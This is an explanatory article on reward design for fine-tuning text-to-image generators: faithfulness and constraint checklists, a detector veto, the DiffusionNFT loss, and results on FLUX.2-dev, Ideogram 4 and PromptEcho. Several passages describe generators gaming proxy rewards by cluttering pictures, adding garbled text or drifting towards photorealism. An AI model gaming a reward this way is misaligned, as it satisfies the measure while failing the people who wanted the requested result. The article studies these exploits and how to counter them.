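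How the rewards are combined also matters. A plain sum lets the reward with the widest spread dominate, so the researchers rescale each reward within its group of pictures before adding them. The rescaled version won 51.3% of comparisons against a plain sum. But on faithfulness alone, the plain sum won by 57.2% to 42.8%, so the small overall advantage came from looks. The faithfulness figures are rough, because a keyword search extracted them from the judge's written reasoning and found no verdict in 30 to 40% of cases.

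### Clutter and the constraint checklist

A generator can exploit a checklist of requested items by putting every item in plain view. Ban and colleagues describe a prompt in which children's toys should appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. A generator trained on both preference and the faithfulness checklist added a solid wooden toy horse on the table. The horse makes the toys easy to recognise, and nothing in the checklist penalises adding it. This kind of training tends to produce crowded pictures that show each requested item explicitly.

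Training on the faithfulness checklist alone caused other damage. Pictures lost detail, and some also lost the style and scenery that the prompt asked for, even though the checklist is supposed to protect these. A faithfulness reward is also a proxy, and optimisation can continue past the point where it improves faithfulness.

Ban and colleagues therefore add a second checklist for things that shouldn't be in the picture. Its questions cover anything the prompt rules out, the background, any style the prompt names, and prominent objects or decoration that nobody requested. A "yes" means that the picture complies, and the reward is again the share of yeses.

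A language model labels each prompt as strict (a pixel-art spaceship "with no background"), neutral or open ("cat in red moccasins"), depending on how much the prompt leaves open. The constraint reward applies only to strict prompts, which make up 31% of the training set. When Ban and colleagues applied it to all prompts, the generator turned harmless backgrounds white.

The labels are fairly reliable. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts themselves, and their labels matched the model's on whether a prompt was strict 89.5% of the time. The model missed 22 of the 122 prompts they considered strict. A neutral prompt can also contain an explicit restriction, such as a street without cars. The language model writes a question about that restriction, but the published formula gives the question no weight.

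### Detectors and the veto

For the preference reward, Ban and colleagues trained their own Bradley–Terry model on five million votes from Arena, a public website where people compare pictures from two anonymous generators. The model is built on Qwen3.6-27B, a vision-language model, with a single output added for the score. During training, they slightly changed the pictures' colours and added faint noise so that the score would depend less on such surface features.

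After training a first generator on preference and both checklists, the researchers went through 205 of its failures and found two recurring exploits. One was garbled or unrequested lettering, such as meaningless strings on a napkin. The other was the drift towards photorealism, for example when a prompt named the style of the Swedish illustrator Elsa Beskow. They built a detector for each:

- **Garbled text.** The judge looks at one picture and reports whether it contains misspelled, meaningless or needlessly repeated text. This check runs on every picture.
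- **Photographic drift.** The judge sees the new picture next to one that the base generator made from the same prompt, and says which is more photorealistic. It sees each pair in both orders. This check runs only when the prompt calls for a style other than photography.

A detector could simply add to the reward whenever a picture passes. That would give the generator another score to exploit. Leaving out all lettering, for instance, satisfies the text detector even when the user wants a shop sign. Ban and colleagues use the detectors as a veto instead. Let P be a picture's preference score, rescaled so that the batch average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, and let V be 1 if an applicable detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise. The preference score that counts is

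P′ = P − V · max(P, 0)

If a storybook illustration has turned photographic, V = 1. When P is 1.5, P′ = 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, so the picture loses everything it gained from looking attractive. When P is −0.8, P′ is also −0.8, because max(P, 0) is 0. If V = 0, P′ equals P in both cases, so passing the detectors adds nothing to the score.

The veto removes the gain from an exploit without adding a penalty. A vetoed picture counts as average on preference, and it can still have the highest total in its group if it does well on the checklists. A picture vetoed by mistake loses no more than its preference gain.

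The total reward is

R = P′ + F + g · C

where F and C are the rescaled faithfulness and constraint scores, and g is 1 for strict prompts and 0 for all others. All three parts have equal weight. Equal weight doesn't guarantee that faithfulness wins a conflict, because a picture can still gain overall by dropping one small requirement if that raises its preference score enough.

### From the reward to the generator

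Ban and colleagues train with *DiffusionNFT*, a method that Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) developed as an alternative to Flow-GRPO. The method needs only the finished picture and its reward, not the steps that produced it. The program adds noise to the picture, as in ordinary training, and the network predicts a velocity.

Let u be the velocity that points back to this picture, v_old the prediction of the version that made it, and v the new prediction. Each picture also has a weight q between 0 and 1, which is above one half if the picture did better than the others from the same prompt. With Ban and colleagues' settings, the loss is

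q · ‖v − u‖² + (1 − q) · ‖(2v_old − v) − u‖²

For a single noisy picture, setting the gradient to zero gives

v = v_old + (2q − 1) · (u − v_old)

An average picture has q = 0.5 and leaves the prediction unchanged. A picture whose total reward is one standard deviation above its group's average has q = 0.6, so the best new prediction lies a fifth of the way from the old one towards that picture. For a picture one standard deviation below the average, the best new prediction lies the same distance in the opposite direction. When Zheng and colleagues removed the second term, which moves the prediction away from below-average pictures, rewards collapsed almost immediately.

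Zheng and colleagues used the method to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium without classifier-free guidance, and raised GenEval from 0.24 to 0.98 in about 1,000 steps. Flow-GRPO took more than 5,000 steps to reach 0.95. But training on PickScore alone left GenEval at 0.53, below the 0.63 that the untuned generator achieves with guidance. Training on a mixture of PickScore, CLIP similarity, HPSv2.1, GenEval and text accuracy gave much better results overall, with GenEval at 0.94 and held-out ImageReward at 1.49, up from 0.85 for the untuned generator with guidance.

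### Results on two strong generators

Ban and colleagues tuned versions of FLUX.2-dev. For 1,000 prompts from Arena users, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 each compared the tuned generators' pictures with the base generator's. The table gives the share of comparisons won by each generator that was tuned either with the new Arena model as its preference reward or with no preference reward.

| Training reward | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
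|---|---|---|
| Mixture adapted from DiffusionNFT | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Faithfulness only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Preference only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| The same, with gated constraints | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| The same, with gated constraints and vetoes | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Average of the last two generators | 66.0% | 57.2% |

Preference-only training, which used five million votes, barely beat the base generator when Gemini judged the images and lost to it when GPT-5.4 did. Its images were less faithful to the prompt than the base generator's, and the gap grew as training went on, although their visual quality held up. Adding the faithfulness checklist made the largest difference, but the votes were still useful in combination with it. With a preference model trained on 10,000 votes, the gated version won 53.7% of comparisons, and with 100,000 it won 60.7%.

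The evidence that the constraint checklist helps is weaker. It raised the win rate by 5.3 points with Gemini as the judge, more than the uncertainty of about 2.5 points on each figure, but by only 0.4 points with GPT-5.4. When PickScore was the preference reward, the gain was 0.4 points with Gemini and 7.4 with GPT-5.4. On 791 prompts from an outside benchmark, the gain was 0.7 points with Gemini as the judge. The evidence for the gate is stronger, since applying the constraints to every prompt reduced the win rate in all these comparisons, by between 0.6 and 11 points.

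A veto was clearly better than an added reward. By Gemini's judgement, the generator trained with vetoes won 63.5% of comparisons against the base, and the one rewarded for passing the detectors won 52.6%. With PickScore the gap was wider, at 57.1% against 41.9%. But a generator trained with no detectors won 64.2%. The experiment therefore shows that a veto does much less harm than an added reward, but not that detectors improve pictures overall. The version with vetoes won more of its comparisons through clean text (9% against 3%) and faithfulness (16% against 9%), which suggests that the detectors had some of the intended effect. Ban and colleagues don't report how often the two exploits remained.

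They then repeated the first stage on Ideogram 4, an open generator known for rendering text, with an extra reward for correct lettering. Gemini preferred the images from preference-only training in only 26.6% of comparisons, and those from the gated combination in 55.3%. For the version without constraints, Gemini gave a win rate of 40.1% and GPT-5.4 gave 57.9% on the same pictures, so the choice of model judge can substantially affect the results.

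Live votes on Arena's leaderboard are the strongest evidence that people like the results. FLUX.2-dev's score rose from 1,133 to 1,202 after tuning. A 69-point lead means people would choose the tuned generator's picture over the original's about 60% of the time. Ideogram 4 gained 19.5 points, which corresponds to about 53%, but its new score has an uncertainty of 13 points.

These votes measure preference, which is a poor guide to fidelity even when comparing different generators. *Arena-T2I Hard* tested 11 leading closed generators. Recraft V4 came fourth on the checklist despite ranking 29th on the public leaderboard, while HunyuanImage 3.0 came tenth despite ranking 15th. Several of the researchers also have a conflict of interest, because they work for the company that runs Arena. The votes, the training prompts and most of the test prompts come from its site. Although the voting was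 blind, a generator trained on the taste of Arena's users should do better with those users than with others.

The model-judged results have other limits. Ban and colleagues tested two base generators with one random seed each. They chose the best of five checkpoints using the same 1,000 prompts on which they report the win rates, which biases those rates upward, although the averaged generator still won 60.1% on the outside benchmark. A language model also expanded every test prompt before generation, so the tests don't measure how well the generators follow a user's own wording. Nobody checked the faithfulness questions by hand.

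### The part that distance still plays

The drift detector is effectively a proximity check, since it compares the output with the base generator's image for the same prompt. It is less restrictive than a KL penalty because it flags change in only one property, in one direction, and only where the prompt makes that change a fault. A generator can correct the number of dogs in a cartoon without triggering the detector, whereas the same correction would increase a KL penalty. The detector still misses mistakes that the base generator already makes. If the base image is too photographic for the requested style, an equally photographic output passes.

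Ban and colleagues also use an ordinary KL penalty, though the loss in the main text doesn't include one. The appendix lists a penalty weight of 0.0001 for FLUX.2 and 0.001 for Ideogram 4. They report no run without the penalty, so its contribution is unknown. If the preference-only runs used the same settings, the penalty was too weak to stop their images from becoming less faithful to the prompt.

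In *Arena-T2I Hard*, training Stable Diffusion on HPSv3 cut its checklist score by 14%, even with a penalty weight of 0.01. Training FLUX.1-dev on PickScore and the checklist, with no KL penalty, raised its checklist score by 10.5%. The generators and rewards differ, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it shows that a generator can become more faithful to the prompt without a distance penalty and less faithful with a mild one.

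Averaging two generators may also move the result back towards the base model, because the average keeps half of each generator's LoRA changes and these partly cancel where they disagree. If the two sets of changes were equally large and at right angles, the averaged change would be 29% smaller than either. Some of the improvement from 64.2% to 66.0% could come from this smaller change, much as scaling down the added weights helped in the DRaFT experiments. Ban and colleagues averaged two checkpoints from a single run and got 64.4%, but such checkpoints probably differ too little to test this explanation. Scaling down one generator's changes would be a better test.

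### Reciting the prompt from the picture

Work from outside Arena supports the basic idea with a different kind of check. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PromptEcho*, show a picture to an unmodified vision-language model, ask it to describe the picture, and measure how probable it finds the user's prompt as the answer. For a prompt of n tokens w₁ to wₙ, the reward is

(1/n) · Σ log p(wᵢ | picture, w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

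The model assigns a probability to each token of the prompt, given the picture and the tokens before it, without generating any text. Suppose it gives "fly" a probability of 0.9 when the picture contains one and 0.05 when it doesn't. The logarithms of these probabilities differ by 2.9. Averaged over a prompt of five tokens, a missing fly lowers the reward by 0.58, but over 300 tokens it lowers it by only 0.01. For long prompts, small differences in how well the picture fits the rest of the description could therefore outweigh a missing object, a weakness this reward shares with a long checklist.

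Liu and colleagues at Alibaba and Zhejiang University trained two strong open generators on detailed captions written by the same vision-language model. Scores on GenEval, which was not used in training, rose from 0.75 to 0.82 for Z-Image and from 0.74 to 0.79 for QwenImage-2512. The gains were largest on skills where preference models tend to be weak. For Z-Image, the counting score rose from 0.75 to 0.85 and the position score from 0.41 to 0.52. Gemini rated the tuned Z-Image more faithful for 61.5% of 2,000 detailed captions, and the untuned version for 34.7%.

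They then asked the same vision-language model to rate how well each picture matched its prompt and trained on those ratings. The GenEval score reached only 0.76, and on the detailed captions the tuned generator won slightly less often than the untuned one. The vision-language model had often given every picture from a prompt the same rating, so the generator had nothing to learn from those prompts. The object detector in the artefact tests by Hong and colleagues had the same problem. Rewards based on token probabilities, such as ArtifactReward's probability of "no", avoid such ties, and a checklist makes them rarer by asking many questions.

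With a vision-language model of 8 billion parameters instead of 32 billion, the GenEval score rose only to 0.77. Liu and colleagues expect the reward to fail where the model misreads images, for instance by missing subtle spelling errors. Their tests measure only how well images follow prompts and include no human votes, so they do not show whether the images became less attractive, as they did when Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2 only on faithfulness to the prompt.
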